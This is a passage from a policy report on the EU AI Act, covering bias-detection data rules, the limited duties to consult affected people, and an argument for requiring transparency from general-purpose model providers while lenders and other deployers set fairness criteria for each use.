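The amendment also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This removes one obstacle to measuring error rates by race or disability, but those rates still can't be measured if nobody collected the data, as was the case with RadioVal.

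Even when the rules apply in full, deployers will have no general duty to consult affected people. Article 27 requires some of them, including public bodies and lenders, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The Act's preamble says only that these deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups where appropriate. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty does not require employers to ask for their views.

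The Code is similarly permissive about participation. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* mentions interviews, surveys and community consultation as ways for providers to learn how a model affects people, including vulnerable groups. These methods gather information but give the people consulted no say in what the provider does next.

Deployers can voluntarily do more. ETUC describes a guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide recommends involving affected people or their proxies in judging how severe and how likely the harms are. If Amsterdam had run its pilot under the AI Act, it would have had to write an assessment of Smart Check, but it could still have overruled the Participation Council.

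### Transparency for models, criteria for uses

Fairness rules are harder to write for general-purpose models than for credit scoring. A group fairness metric needs a decision, groups to compare and, usually, a record of the correct decision for each person. A general-purpose model has none of these until someone uses it for a specific task. A rule requiring equal false positive rates across groups would therefore make sense for a bank that used the model to sort loan applications, but not for the model's developer.

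This is a good argument for demanding transparency from model providers and setting fairness criteria separately for each use. The bank would need to know which languages and dialects the provider had tested, whether the model's answers changed when only a person's name changed, and when an update might alter those results. With that information, the bank, its regulator and borrowers' representatives could choose a metric and a tolerance for loans, while a hospital using the same model could choose different ones.

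Gil Gasiola explains that under the EU AI Act, model providers must give documentation, without being asked, to downstream providers, the companies that build products on their models. The Act's list of information for the AI Office includes methods for detecting identifiable biases, but its list for downstream providers does not. A small company that builds a loan tool may therefore have to find the model's biases itself.

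The argument also suits the largest developers, because publishing a document costs less than repairing a model. During the drafting of the Code, civil society organisations protested against making downstream companies solely responsible for assessing risks, which Corporate Europe Observatory calls a long-standing aim of Big Tech lobbying. A downstream company such as a lender can't retrain the underlying model if it finds a fault in it.

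The law could let lenders choose the fairness criteria and still require the model's provider to investigate the faults they report and fix them where possible. The provider wouldn't need a universal definition of fairness, because the lender's requirement would specify which errors were too frequent and for whom.
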